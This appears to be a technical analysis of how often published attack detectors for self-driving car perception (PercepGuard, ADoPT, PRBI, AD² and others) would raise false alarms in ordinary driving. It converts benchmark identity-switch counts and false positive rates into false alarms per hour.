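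The published counts depend on the confidence threshold. The nuScenes software scores a tracker at many thresholds and, for each class, reports the switches at the threshold that gives the highest MOTA. A car's software may use a lower threshold to avoid missing pedestrians, which would add low-confidence objects and probably more switches. The counts also cover only seven classes of road user within about 50 metres.

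### How nuScenes measures gaps

Besides the longest gap in each track, nuScenes measures the track-initialization duration, the time from an object's first label until the tracker first finds it. The benchmark averages both durations, in seconds, over all objects. If the tracker never finds an object, both equal the object's whole time in view.

Suppose three cars are each in view for 10 seconds. The tracker finds car A after 1 second and then loses it once, for 3 seconds. It finds car B immediately but loses it six times, for half a second each time. It never finds car C.

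| Car | Initialization duration | Longest gap | Fragmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 3 s | 1 |
| B | 0 s | 0.5 s | 6 |
| C | 10 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Average or total | 3.7 s | 4.5 s | 7 |

Car B has the best scores but could trigger a monitor that checks for disappearances six times. Car C, which has the largest effect on both averages, would never trigger it. The two durations could still help in choosing a persistence rule, but an average longest gap doesn't show how many shorter gaps each object had.

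### Trucks on the motorway

Xu and colleagues reported much higher rates on TruckScenes, where they compared three trackers on the same CenterPoint detections. The trackers were CenterPoint's own simple tracker, which matches boxes to tracks by distance, MCTrack, and RadarMOT, which adds radar to MCTrack. The table lists their identity switches on the validation set, for all objects and for subsets by range and weather.

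| Subset | CenterPoint | MCTrack | RadarMOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,278 | 5,325 | 3,716 |
| 0–50 m | 2,766 | 1,804 | 1,321 |
| 50–100 m | 3,107 | 1,704 | 1,451 |
| 100–150 m | 1,518 | 836 | 895 |
| Clear | 3,040 | 2,454 | 1,552 |
| Overcast | 2,753 | 1,775 | 1,307 |
| Rain | 1,458 | 839 | 771 |
| Fog | 173 | 109 | 76 |
| Snow | 38 | 34 | 25 |

The validation set has about 75 clips, or 0.417 hours of driving, according to the published split. At that length, the three totals work out to about 17,500, 12,800 and 8,900 switches an hour. The clip count is estimated from a rounded percentage, but the labels support it. For each tracker, matches, misses and switches add up to 71,339 labelled objects, or about 24 per frame over 75 clips. Even over the entire 4.15-hour dataset, RadarMOT's total would be 895 switches an hour.

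The range and weather counts don't add up to the totals. For MCTrack, the three ranges add up to 4,344 switches, almost a thousand fewer than its total. This is probably because the scoring software chooses a new confidence threshold for each subset, which would mean that the count depends strongly on the threshold.

The weather rows can be used to compare trackers in the same condition, but not to tell whether rain or fog causes more switches, because the driving time in each condition is unknown. RadarMOT had 37 percent fewer switches than MCTrack in clear weather, 30 percent fewer in fog, and only 8 percent fewer in rain. In snow, it had fewer switches but a lower overall accuracy score (17.8 percent, against 20.0 for MCTrack). In darkness, it had a higher score (60.2 percent against 49.4) but more switches (728 against 674). A more accurate tracker can therefore give a monitor more events,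 because it follows more of the difficult objects.

MCTrack also ran on CenterPoint's boxes in the nuScenes comparison by Osterburg and colleagues, which allows a rough check of how much the dataset matters. On nuScenes it had 275 switches among about 86,000 matched boxes, or one for every 157 seconds that it followed an object. On TruckScenes it had one for every 3.7 seconds. Distance explains only part of the difference, since 1,804 of the TruckScenes switches were within 50 metres. The detector was also much less accurate on TruckScenes, with a mean average precision of 33 percent, compared with 58 percent on nuScenes. MCTrack's hand-tuned noise settings may suit city traffic better than motorways. Xu and colleagues describe their results as a conservative baseline, so further tuning could lower the rates considerably.

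Most of the switches happened on motorways, where MCTrack had 3,975 and RadarMOT had 2,702. In cities they had 687 and 577, and in freight terminals 9 and 13. The low labelling rate probably raises the motorway figures. If the tracker's estimate of a car's speed is wrong by 4 metres per second, its predicted position is off by 2 metres after half a second but only 0.4 metres after a tenth of a second. At the cameras' full frame rate, the hourly rate could therefore be well below 8,900.

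## What published temporal attack detectors do on clean driving

The main published false positive rates for temporal attack detectors range from 0 to 9.3 percent on benign data, and one detector reached 17 percent when its developers trained it in a simulator and tested it on real video. One rate is per track, another is per pair of images, and others have no stated unit. Some tests left out events common in real driving, such as identity switches, so a low rate can reflect an easy test as well as a good detector.

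### PercepGuard: does the object move like its label?

Man and colleagues built PercepGuard around a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of the earlier items forward. Each item is one box from an object's track, described by four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. For each new box *b*ᵢ, the network updates its summary *g*,

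*g*ᵢ = *R*(*b*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ₋₁),

and a final layer converts the summary into a probability for each class. PercepGuard compares the most probable class with the detector's label and raises an alarm if they differ. The network never receives the image itself. If a hostile patch makes the detector label a car "person", the car's box is still wide and still keeps pace with traffic, so the network should still classify it as a car.

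Man and colleagues trained the network on hand-drawn boxes from BDD100K's tracking videos and tested it on boxes from YOLOv3. The network classified 95 percent of the test tracks correctly among five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks), and they report the other 5 percent as the false positive rate. In the CARLA simulator, with three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs), the rate was 8 percent.

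In the simulator tests, the network was wrong 5 percent of the time in cross-validation, apparently on the simulator's own exact boxes, and 8 percent of the time with YOLOv3's boxes. The difference suggests how much the detector's errors contribute. Man and colleagues attribute the increase to YOLOv3's training on real photographs, which look different from rendered images. Giving the network the car's own speed or the object's relative velocity didn't reduce the false positives, although it helped greatly against attackers who knew about the monitor.

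Small box errors are probably not the main trigger. The team searched for the smallest change to a ten-box sequence that would make the network choose a different class. In more than 87 percent of 181 sequences, the altered boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. The 2-pixel error calculated earlier for a pedestrian at 50 metres is a smaller change, with an IoU of 0.71.

Man and colleagues instead attribute false positives to objects of different classes that move alike. From a turning car, a pedestrian on the pavement moves across the image much as a crossing car does from a car waiting at a red light. Occlusion could have a similar effect by changing a box's shape. If a van hides three-quarters of a car whose box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, the detector may draw a box 25 pixels wide and 50 high, which has the proportions of a person.

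### What PercepGuard's 5 percent leaves open

PercepGuard repeats its comparison at every new box once a track reaches a minimum number of boxes, so it has many chances to raise an alarm on each track. The 5 percent is the share of box sequences the network misclassifies. BDD100K's tracking set has 3.3 million boxes for 130,000 objects, or about 25 per object, which allows 21 comparisons if the minimum is five. If each comparison had an independent 5 percent chance of error, 66 percent of tracks would trigger at least one alarm. Successive comparisons share most of their boxes, so the real share is probably much closer to 5 percent, but the published result doesn't show how close.

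The rate may also leave out false alarms caused by the detector's own labelling errors. Man and colleagues derive it from the network's accuracy, which normally means agreement with the true class. In a moving car, however, PercepGuard compares the network's class with the detector's label. If YOLOv3 briefly labels a truck "car" while the network correctly classifies it as a truck, PercepGuard raises an alarm, but a test against the true class would count the network's answer as correct.

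Some of these alarms would concern differences that hardly matter for safety. Man and colleagues suggest that cars, buses and trucks could form a single "vehicle" class because they behave similarly. Merging them would prevent alarms caused by confusing the three, but not the others. The simulator test already used a single vehicle class and still had a false alarm rate of 8 percent.

The claimed reaction time also depends on an untested frame rate. The network's accuracy levels off at four or five boxes, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the BDD100K labels they used come at 5 frames a second, so five boxes take a full second. An object that crosses the image at 60 pixels a second moves 12 pixels between boxes at 5 frames a second and 2 pixels at 30. A network trained on 12-pixel steps might underestimate the object's speed in the 30-frame video,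 so it would probably need retraining or would have to skip frames. Ordinary box jitter is also as large as a 2-pixel step.

Missed detections create a related problem because the network's input doesn't include the time of each detection. If the detector misses a moving object for three frames, the next box shows four frames of movement in one step, which looks like sudden acceleration. Man and colleagues don't describe how they treated such gaps in testing.

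One variant, trained in CARLA and tested on BDD100K, had a false positive rate of 17 percent. Another replaced the boxes with features that describe each object's surroundings, taken from SCEME, an existing single-frame attack detector. Its false positive rate was 3 percent on five-frame sequences with four classes.

The team also drove with a screen or projector displaying attacks and detected 43 of the 45 attacks, but reported no false positive rate for clean footage from those drives. For safety, they drove at times and places with little traffic, so such a rate would have been of little use for estimating false positives on busy streets.

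### Comparing a frame with an altered copy of itself

In *Weighted Average Precision*, Chai, Lu and Velipasalar run the object detector twice on each frame, once on the original image and once on a copy with fewer brightness levels. The mildest reduction is from 8 bits per colour channel to 7, which halves the levels from 256 to 128. Reducing the levels often disrupts an attack's finely tuned pixel pattern, so the two lists of boxes should differ more when an attack is present.

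To measure the difference, the software pairs boxes that have the same class and enough overlap. It then computes a weighted average of four quantities:

- *D*ₜₚ measures how much the paired boxes differ in area and confidence.
- *D*_fp adds up the area and confidence of boxes found only in the copy.
- *D*_fn does the same for boxes found only in the original.
- *D*_error is the number of unpaired boxes divided by the number of pairs plus unpaired boxes.

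The software raises an alarm only if the distance exceeds a threshold in three consecutive frames. This rule is the only temporal part of the check, because the software never compares boxes from one frame with boxes from the next. If the detector misses a parked car in both the original and the copy, the distance for that car stays at zero, no matter how many frames the detector misses it for.

Borderline objects can still trigger it, because the coarser brightness levels can push a car's score below the detection threshold in the copy alone. Chai and colleagues note that changing a benign image mostly affects the detection of smaller objects, so they give small boxes less weight by converting each area *m* to *m*/(*m* + *α*), where *α* is a constant. But *D*_error does not depend on box size. If the copy lacks one of the original's ten boxes, *D*_error is 0.1 whether the missing box is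 the smallest or the largest.

Chai and colleagues report 2.86 percent false positives and 3.16 percent false negatives on driving images from Berkeley's BDD10K set and from Cityscapes, but they do not state the unit. The false positive rate probably applies to groups of three frames, because the two rates would mean an accuracy of 97.0 percent if the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. That is within the range of 91.2 to 97.6 percent they report for the three-frame rule and well above the roughly 73 percent reached with single frames.

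The single-frame and three-frame results are hard to reconcile, though. One frame below the threshold cancels the alarm, so missing only 3.16 percent of attacks requires the distance to exceed the threshold in at least 96.8 percent of attacked frames. With a single-frame accuracy of 73 percent, the detector would then also flag about half of all clean frames. Three clean frames in a row would exceed the threshold about 13 percent of the time if frames were independent, and more often if high distances cluster. The reported 2.86 percent is much lower, so the two tests probably differed in more than the number of frames.

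An earlier version, *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020), gives no figures for the two error rates, only "x%". Against C&W, the only attack in both versions, three-frame accuracy rose from 85.4 to 97.6 percent, while single-frame accuracy stayed at 72 percent.

The alarm formula also changed. The earlier one multiplies the signs of (distance − threshold) over successive frames. As written, two frames below the threshold and one above give (−1) × (−1) × 1 = 1, the same as three frames above, so a single frame above the threshold could raise an alarm. The later formula fixes this by using 0 for a frame below the threshold. If the earlier software followed its formula, the change may explain some of the improvement.

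### Comparing consecutive lists of objects

In collaborative perception, several vehicles share lidar data, and each can combine the others' data with its own into one list of objects. A hostile vehicle can send false data that hides real objects or creates imaginary ones. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, propose to detect this by comparing the current list with the last trusted one. Their system, PRBI, uses the Jaccard similarity,

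*J* = matched objects / (objects in list 1 + objects in list 2 − matched objects),

where two boxes match if their IoU is high enough. The formula is closely related to the previous detector's *D*_error, which equals 1 − *J* when both use the same matches.

The similarity was around 0.8 in benign driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. If both lists contain nine objects and eight of them match, the similarity is 8 / (9 + 9 − 8) = 0.8, so one object has disappeared and one has appeared. A single badly placed box has the same effect, because its old position counts as a loss and its new position as a gain. A value of 0.8 therefore means noticeable change from one frame to the next, even in a simulator without attacks.

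Some of that change may be real. The formula doesn't predict motion, so if a car 4.5 metres long moves 1.5 metres between frames, its new box has an IoU of 3 / 6 = 0.5 with its previous one. A car moves that far between frames at 15 metres per second if there are 10 frames a second, but at only 3 metres per second if there are 2. If the matching rule required an IoU above 0.5, the car would count as one loss and one gain even though the detector found it in both frames.

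PRBI treats a frame as suspicious if the similarity falls below 0.35. The number of objects in view determines whether one error can cause that. The table assumes that both lists are equally long and that each object independently has a one-in-nine chance of failing to match, the rate in the nine-object example.

| Objects in each list | Failed matches needed for an alarm | Similarity at that point | Share of benign frames flagged |
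|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.15% |

On a road with only two other cars, one misplaced box is enough to cause a false alarm, but with nine objects, five have to fail at once. That would be very rare if failures were independent, but glare or a bump in the road can affect many objects in the same frame, so the real share of frames with false alarms could be higher.

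An average near 0.8 doesn't show how often the benign value falls below 0.35. If the similarity were 0.9 in seven frames out of eight and 0.1 in the eighth, it would average 0.8, but PRBI would flag every eighth frame. Yu and colleagues describe the benign values as tightly clustered, which makes such an extreme case less likely. They plot the distribution for two scenes and say the others, from urban, suburban and intersection driving, show the same trend, but they don't report what share of benign frames fell below 0.35.

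In most tests, PRBI never wrongly identified an honest vehicle as malicious. With two attackers among five vehicles, the rate of wrongful identification was 6 percent at the default settings and reached 11 percent when the system based its decision on fewer frames. All these tests included at least one attacker, so they don't measure false alarms in benign driving. The same limitation applies to the finding that any threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 avoided wrongful identifications.

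False alarms also do less harm here than in a monitor that stops the car. When the similarity drops, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's combined list against the earlier one. An isolated natural dip leads to some extra computing and perhaps the temporary loss of an honest vehicle's data. Yu and colleagues accept that, with their threshold, PRBI may occasionally misjudge benign vehicles in a single frame, but they argue that later frames correct the error. That works if the dips are brief, but an object that flickers for several seconds could cause a series of dips.

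### Lidar points without a history

Fake lidar returns can make perception software detect an object that isn't there. Cho's *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems* describes ADoPT, a check that looks for groups of points with no counterpart in earlier scans. ADoPT uses earlier scans to predict where points should be now and merges the predicted points with the new scan. It then groups nearby points using DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, and discards every group that contains a predicted point. It treats any remaining group as a fake object.

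ADoPT works on points, so it doesn't react when the object detector loses or relabels a car. Its false alarms are more likely to come from real objects that have just come into view, such as a car emerging from a side street. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van may cause no alarm at first, because the clustering can join the pedestrian's points to the van's. Cho reports that an attack placing a fake car beside a real vehicle escaped detection for the same reason.

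The false positive rate depends on two clustering settings, the minimum number of points in a group and the maximum distance between neighbouring points.

| Attack | Minimum points | Maximum distance | False positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fake points | 17 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Sparse fake points | 9 | 0.75 | 9.3% | 85.4% |

The type of attack a car will face isn't known in advance. If the car ran both settings and raised an alarm when either detected an attack, its false positive rate would be between 9.3 and 13.8 percent, depending on how often their false alarms coincided.

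Cho chose the settings that came closest to 100 percent detection with no false positives. This treats a percentage point of missed attacks as equal to a percentage point of false alarms, even though nearly all driving is benign. A manufacturer would probably accept more missed attacks in return for far fewer false alarms, so the settings in the table may not be the ones a real car would use. If Cho chose and evaluated the settings on the same data, the rates may also be somewhat optimistic.

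The minimum number of points also determines which real objects can cause an alarm. By the earlier rough geometry, a pedestrian returns about 18 lidar points at 50 metres and about 9 at 70 metres. With a minimum of 17 points, a pedestrian much beyond 50 metres returns too few to form a group, so neither a real pedestrian nor an equally sparse fake one would trigger the check.

An appendix gives the rates without a unit. ADoPT checks one incoming scan at a time, so the rates are probably per scan.

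### A zero false positive rate from simulated images

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the same name that uses camera images rather than object lists. It takes images from three cameras at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. A convolutional network condenses each image into 64 numbers. Two transformer modules (networks that relate every item in a set to every other) then compare the three views with one another and the two moments with each other. The detector classifies the input as benign or as one of the three attacks used in training. One attack uses sound to disturb the camera's stabilizer and blur the image, another adds ghost objects, and the third uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes.

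AD² flagged none of the 1,780 benign test pairs. CyberDet, an existing detector in the same comparison, flagged 2.5 percent, and a simple measure of blur flagged about 10 percent. Two methods that look for unusual images without learning specific attacks flagged more than 99 percent.

There are probably fewer than 1,780 independent benign examples. A pair is benign if its second moment is clean, even if the first is under attack. The class sizes are exactly what 445 moments would produce if the team had used each one in every combination of clean and attacked frames. In that case, only 445 benign pairs would be clean at both moments, as in ordinary driving, and the other 1,335 would have an attack at the first. With zero errors in 445 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 0.67 percent, by the same 95 percent bound used earlier, or about eight flagged pairs a minute at 20 comparisons a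 second.

The labelling rule also casts doubt on how much AD² relies on change over time. The label depends only on whether the second frame is under attack. A change from a clean frame to an attacked one is labelled "attack", but an equally abrupt change from an attacked frame to a clean one is labelled "benign". Two attacked frames can look alike and are still labelled "attack". The network could therefore solve the task largely by recognizing blur, ghost patterns and stripes in the second frame.

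If it does, an object the detector loses for a few frames wouldn't trigger AD², but ordinary motion blur might, because it resembles the first attack. Streaks from a low sun could also look like interference. The benign test images come from a single simulated route of 1,130 metres, different from the training route. Sahu and colleagues leave real-world evaluation for later work.

### The same alarm in four units

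A single false alarm can produce very different false positive rates. Suppose a ten-second clip at 5 frames a second shows eight cars throughout. A monitor wrongly flags one of them during the last ten frames and raises no other alarms.

| Unit | Flagged | Total | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Frames | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Tracks | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Boxes | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |

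Each of the four rates describes a single alarm event. PercepGuard's 5 percent rate is per track, so the number of false alarms depends on how many objects the car passes. Man and colleagues found that the rate stayed around 5 percent whether a scene contained one object or five. If errors are independent, five objects give a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. AD²'s rate is per pair of moments and doesn't depend directly on traffic, but AD² makes 20 decisions a second, so even a very small rate would matter. Converting either rate to alarms per hour requires further assumptions about traffic and how false alarms cluster.

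A rate per track also depends on the mix of classes. Man and colleagues used about 5,000 of BDD100K's 130,000 objects because the original classes were so unbalanced. Suppose the five classes were equally common in the test, with an error rate of 2 percent for cars and 5.75 percent for each of the others. The average would be 5 percent, but on a road where 90 percent of objects are cars, it would be about 2.4 percent. If cars had the highest error rate and the test average were still 5 percent, the rate on that road would be above 5 percent.

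### Which ordinary events the tests contained

The PercepGuard test probably left out identity switches. The team linked YOLOv3's boxes across frames by matching them to the hand-labelled boxes, so each sequence followed one real object. A tracker in a car has no such labels. If it swaps a cyclist and a pedestrian, PercepGuard receives a track that begins with one person's movement and continues with the other's, and the track's label may fit only the second part. Since published trackers switch identities between 16 and 17,500 times an hour, these switches could add many false alarms not counted in the 5 percent.

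Some identity switches would make false alarms less likely. When a car returns with a new track number after a gap, PercepGuard starts a new history and can't raise an alarm until it has enough boxes. If such switches were frequent, they would also give an attacker more time before each first check. For the same reason, an object that is in view for only three frames can't cause an alarm if the minimum is five boxes.

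The other four detectors don't use track numbers, so identity switches can't affect them directly. It matters more whether their test images and scans contained difficult conditions. The PercepGuard test on BDD100K used real video, so it probably included some glare, darkness and occlusion, although selecting 5,000 objects may have changed how much of these it contained. The tests on BDD10K and Cityscapes also used real images, but Chai and colleagues give no separate results for light or weather.

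The benign tests of AD² and PRBI were all simulated. Occlusion occurs naturally in a simulator, because simulated vans hide simulated pedestrians, but sensor noise, automatic exposure and dirt on a lens occur only if someone adds them. Neither team reports separate results for rain, darkness or low sun, though glare matters less for PRBI because it uses lidar. Their results are therefore weakest as evidence about the small disturbances that make borderline detections flicker on a real road.

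The table lists each detector's results on clean driving. The false alarm triggers are partly inferred from how the detectors work, since none of the teams counted false alarms by cause.

| Detector | What it compares | Likely natural trigger | Benign test data | False positive rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | class implied by a track's boxes with the detector's label | partial occlusion, similar motion, wrong label, identity switch | BDD100K, real video | 5% | track |
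| PercepGuard | same | same | CARLA, simulated | 8% | track |
| Weighted average precision | boxes in a frame with boxes in an altered copy, over three frames | small or borderline objects | BDD10K and Cityscapes, real images | 2.86% | not stated, probably three-frame group |
| ADoPT, dense setting | new lidar points with points predicted from earlier scans | object newly in view | not given with the rate | 4.5% | not stated, probably scan |
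| ADoPT, sparse setting | same | same | not given with the rate | 9.3% | not stated, probably scan |
| PRBI | current object list with the last trusted list | lost or misplaced boxes, especially with few objects in view | V2X-Sim, simulated | none reported (similarity about 0.8) | – |
| AD² | images from three cameras at two moments | motion blur, glare | CARLA, one simulated route | 0% of 1,780 | pair of moments |

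## From a false positive rate to false alarms per hour

A monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 360 frames an hour if it checks ten frames a second, but only one frame every 100 hours if it makes a single check each hour. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, call the false alarm rate misleading for this reason. Their monitors compare a plant's sensor readings with the predictions of a physical model, much as a temporal attack detector compares boxes with the way real objects move. They recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms instead,

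E[*T*_fa] = *T*_E / *n*_FA,

where *T*_E is the length of a test without attacks and *n*_FA is the number of false alarms in it. False alarms per hour is the inverse of this. The measure also works for monitors that don't decide at fixed intervals, such as one that waits for another reading when the evidence is unclear.

### The conversions

Most published tests report the false positive rate as a share of frames, boxes or tracks, so converting it to false alarms per hour requires information about the camera and the traffic. In the table, *f* is the number of frames per second, *N* the average number of objects in view, *K* the number of new tracks per hour, *S* the number of identity switches per hour, and *L* the average length of an alarm in frames.

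| Published rate | Alarm events per hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, share of frames flagged | 3,600 · *f* · *a* / *L* | 1% at 10 frames a second and *L* = 5: 72 |
| *b*, share of boxes flagged | 3,600 · *f* · *N* · *b* / *L* | the same with 10 objects in view: 720 |
| *p*, share of tracks flagged | *K* · *p* | 5% of 7,300 tracks: 365 |
| *s*, share of identity switches flagged | *S* · *s* | 10% of 290 switches: 29 |

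The length *L* matters as much as the rate. At 1 percent and 10 frames a second, the 360 frames flagged each hour could be about 360 alarms of one frame each or 36 alarms of one second each. A warning light would flash for a tenth of a second about every 10 seconds in the first case, and come on for a full second about every 100 seconds in the second.

At 10 frames a second, one flagged frame an hour requires *a* to be 1/36,000, or 0.0028 percent. If alarms last ten frames on average, a rate of 0.028 percent gives one alarm event an hour. Both rates are far below the 2.86 to 9.3 percent that most of the published detectors reached.

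### PercepGuard in BDD100K traffic

The 1,600 training and validation clips in BDD100K's tracking set last 40 seconds each, or 17.8 hours in total, and contain about 130,000 objects. About 7,300 new objects therefore appear per hour of video. If PercepGuard, which compares each object's label with its movement, wrongly flags 5 percent of them, it raises about 365 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

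The object count is sound, but it comes from separate clips rather than continuous driving. Yu and colleagues list 3.3 million boxes in 318,000 frames, or 10.4 objects per frame, so each clip starts with about ten objects already in view. All of them are counted as new, though most would have appeared earlier on a continuous drive. Removing these starting objects cuts about 16,600 tracks and lowers the estimate to 320 false alarms an hour.

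Occlusion, on the other hand, raises the figure. Yu and colleagues counted 49,418 cases in which an object was hidden or left the frame and later reappeared. The object keeps its old number in the labels, but a tracker in a car may start a new track, which creates another chance for a false alarm from PercepGuard. That is 2,200 reappearances an hour if the count covers all 2,000 clips, or 2,800 if it covers only the 1,600. The first is more likely, because Yu and colleagues also report one occlusion per 3.51 tracks, which implies about 173,000 tracks. If every reappearance started a new track, the original 365 false alarms an hour would become 480 to 505.

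Short tracks lower the estimate, because PercepGuard needs about five boxes before it can raise an alarm. If track lengths were roughly exponentially distributed with BDD100K's average of 25 boxes, about 15 percent of tracks would be too short, and the estimate would fall from 365 to 310. Real traffic may contain more very short tracks than this distribution predicts. But a monitor running at the camera's full 30 frames a second would collect five boxes so quickly that few tracks would be too short.

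The class mix could change the result far more than any of these corrections. If the test by Man and colleagues gave the five classes equal weight, an average error of 5 percent could mean 5 percent for every class, or 25 percent for one class and none for the others. The table applies these cases to the class counts in the supplement by Yu and colleagues.

| Class | New tracks per hour | False alarms, 5% error in every class | All errors on cars | All errors on buses |
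|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5,460 | 273 | 1,364 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | 1,350 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Trucks | 260 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycles | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buses | 84 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 7,250 | 363 | 1,364 | 21 |

The last two columns are extremes, and the true figure almost certainly lies between them. Cars make up three-quarters of the tracks, so their error rate largely determines the total. Each percentage point of error on cars adds about 55 false alarms an hour, compared with less than one for buses.

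PercepGuard's repeated checks on each track could also raise the total. If the checks were fully independent, 66 percent of tracks would be flagged, as estimated earlier, which would mean about 4,800 false alarms an hour. The true figure is probably far lower, but even modest variation between verdicts on the same track would push the rate above 365 an hour.

Counting by object also overstates how many alarms a driver would notice, because alarms about different objects can overlap. If alarms start at random at a rate *λ* and last *D* on average, the rate of separate alarm periods is *λ* · *e*^(−*λD*). With 365 alarms an hour lasting four seconds each, there are about 243 separate periods an hour, and at least one alarm is active a third of the time.

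The number of false alarms per hour also depends on traffic. KITTI's training videos contain 917 objects in about 8,000 frames, or roughly 4,100 new objects an hour, so a 5 percent false positive rate would produce about 205 false alarms an hour. On a quiet road where a vehicle comes into view every ten seconds, the same rate would produce 18 an hour. Reducing false alarms to one an hour in BDD100K traffic would require a false positive rate of 0.014 percent per track.

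### Detectors that judge frames or scans

The other detectors make a fixed number of decisions a second, so traffic affects their hourly totals less directly. The table assumes 10 decisions a second and uses the units that seemed most likely in the previous section. The last column assumes an average false alarm lasts one second.

| Detector | False positive rate | Flagged decisions per hour | Alarm events per hour |
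|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average precision | 2.86% of three-frame groups | 1,030 | 103 |
| ADoPT, dense setting | 4.5% of scans | 1,620 | 162 |
| ADoPT, sparse setting | 9.3% of scans | 3,350 | 335 |

The one-second alarm length is a guess, and the last column is inversely proportional to it. If an average alarm lasted a fifth of a second, there would be five times as many alarms. If it lasted ten seconds, the weighted average precision detector would raise about ten alarms an hour, but it would still be in alarm 2.86 percent of the time, or 1.7 minutes in every hour.

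PRBI, which compares consecutive lists of objects, has no published false positive rate for benign driving. The shares calculated earlier from its average similarity would give about 54 flagged frames an hour with nine objects in view and about 7,500 with two. Unlike PercepGuard, it would therefore raise most of its false alarms on nearly empty roads.

### Alarms from identity switches

A monitor that treats each unexplained new track number as a possible fake object might flag nearly every identity switch. PercepGuard should flag far fewer, because a switch can mislead it only if a track continues with the boxes of an object from a different class.

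Two tracks drawn at random from BDD100K's five classes differ in class about 40 percent of the time. The figure for identity switches should be lower, because neighbouring objects are probably more alike and many trackers match boxes only within a class. Suppose that 30 percent of switches join two objects in one track, 20 percent of these involve different classes, and half of those lead to an alarm. PercepGuard would then flag 3 percent of all switches. The table multiplies the hourly switch counts by this share and by two larger ones.

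| Tracker and benchmark | Switches per hour | Alarms if 3% trigger one | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasTrack, KITTI | 68 | 2 | 20 | 68 |
| MCTrack, nuScenes | 290 | 9 | 87 | 290 |
| OC-SORT, KITTI | 730 | 22 | 219 | 730 |
| StreamPETR, nuScenes | 1,244 | 37 | 373 | 1,244 |
| RadarMOT, TruckScenes | 8,900 | 267 | 2,670 | 8,900 |

OC-SORT is the most relevant tracker for PercepGuard because it refines SORT, whose matching method Man and colleagues followed. It made 225 identity switches on KITTI's test videos. If 3 percent of its switches caused false alarms, they would add about 22 an hour to PercepGuard's 365. That is a minor part of the total, but it alone would exceed a target of one an hour. To meet that target, a monitor could react to no more than 1 in 730 of OC-SORT's switches.

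For the reasons given earlier, the KITTI figures are probably too low for this purpose and the TruckScenes figure too high.

A monitor that flags every object that vanishes and returns would raise at least 2,200 alarms an hour on BDD100K even with perfect detection and tracking, because that many reappearances occur in the dataset's hand-drawn labels. To avoid these alarms, the monitor would have to recognize that something, such as a truck, had passed in front of the object.

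### What an alarm-free test can prove

Suppose a developer fixes all these problems and the monitor stays silent throughout a benchmark. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of *λ* an hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). This falls below 5 percent once *λT* exceeds 3.0, so an alarm-free test rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above

*λ* = 3 / *T*.

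The nuScenes test set lasts 50 minutes, so no result on it can show that a monitor raises fewer than 3.6 false alarms an hour.

The bound is weaker for any one place. *Language2Drive* (2026) counts 6,008 labelled moments in the set: 3,318 from Boston, 1,894 from Singapore's Queenstown district and 796 from its one-north district. One-north therefore contributes less than seven minutes, and a monitor that raised no alarms there could still have a local rate of 27 false alarms an hour.

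| Benign data without an alarm | Hours | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| AD²'s 445 probably clean pairs | 0.006 | 485 an hour |
| KITTI test set | 0.31 | 9.7 an hour |
| nuScenes test set | 0.83 | 3.6 an hour |
| BDD100K tracking, validation set | 2.2 | 1.4 an hour |
| BDD100K tracking, all clips | 22 | one in 7.4 hours |
| BDD100K, all videos | 1,111 | one in 370 hours |

AD²'s perfect score corresponds to only 22 seconds of driving.

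The last row offers the most practical way to get a better estimate. BDD100K contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds, and only 2,000 of them belong to the tracking set. A team needs labelled objects to measure accuracy, but it can count false alarms without them if it is confident that nobody was attacking the car. It could run a camera-based monitor on all 1,111 hours and have people review only the moments when the monitor raised an alarm. The dashcam videos have no lidar data, so this wouldn't work for ADoPT or PRBI. The monitor would also restart every 40 seconds, so the count might miss alarms that depend on a long history.

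The same reasoning applies to rates per track. Even if PercepGuard had made no errors on the 5,000 objects that Man and colleagues selected, its true error rate could have been 0.06 percent, or more than four false alarms an hour in BDD100K traffic. To show a rate below one an hour, they would have needed about 22,000 clean tracks without an error, which is more than BDD100K's 200 test videos contain. They also tried a version of PercepGuard with an adjustable confidence threshold, which could reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. A test on 5,000 objects could not confirm that a stricter threshold had brought the rate below one false alarm an hour.

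These bounds all assume that false alarms are independent. Caesar and colleagues took their 1,000 nuScenes scenes from 84 recordings, so an average recording supplied about 12 scenes with similar weather and streets. If low sun causes false alarms, it will probably affect many scenes from one recording and none from most others. The 50 minutes then contain less independent evidence than 50 minutes of scenes from separate recordings would. BDD100K has less of this problem because its videos come from more than 50,000 rides, an average of at most about two per ride.

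### How ordinary the recorded driving is

The nuScenes cars covered 242 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of 16 kilometres an hour, which most people would recognize as heavy city traffic. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes Boston and Singapore, where the cars drove, as known for dense traffic and very challenging driving. At 16 kilometres an hour, the test set covers about 13 kilometres, which a car on a motorway would drive in less than ten minutes.

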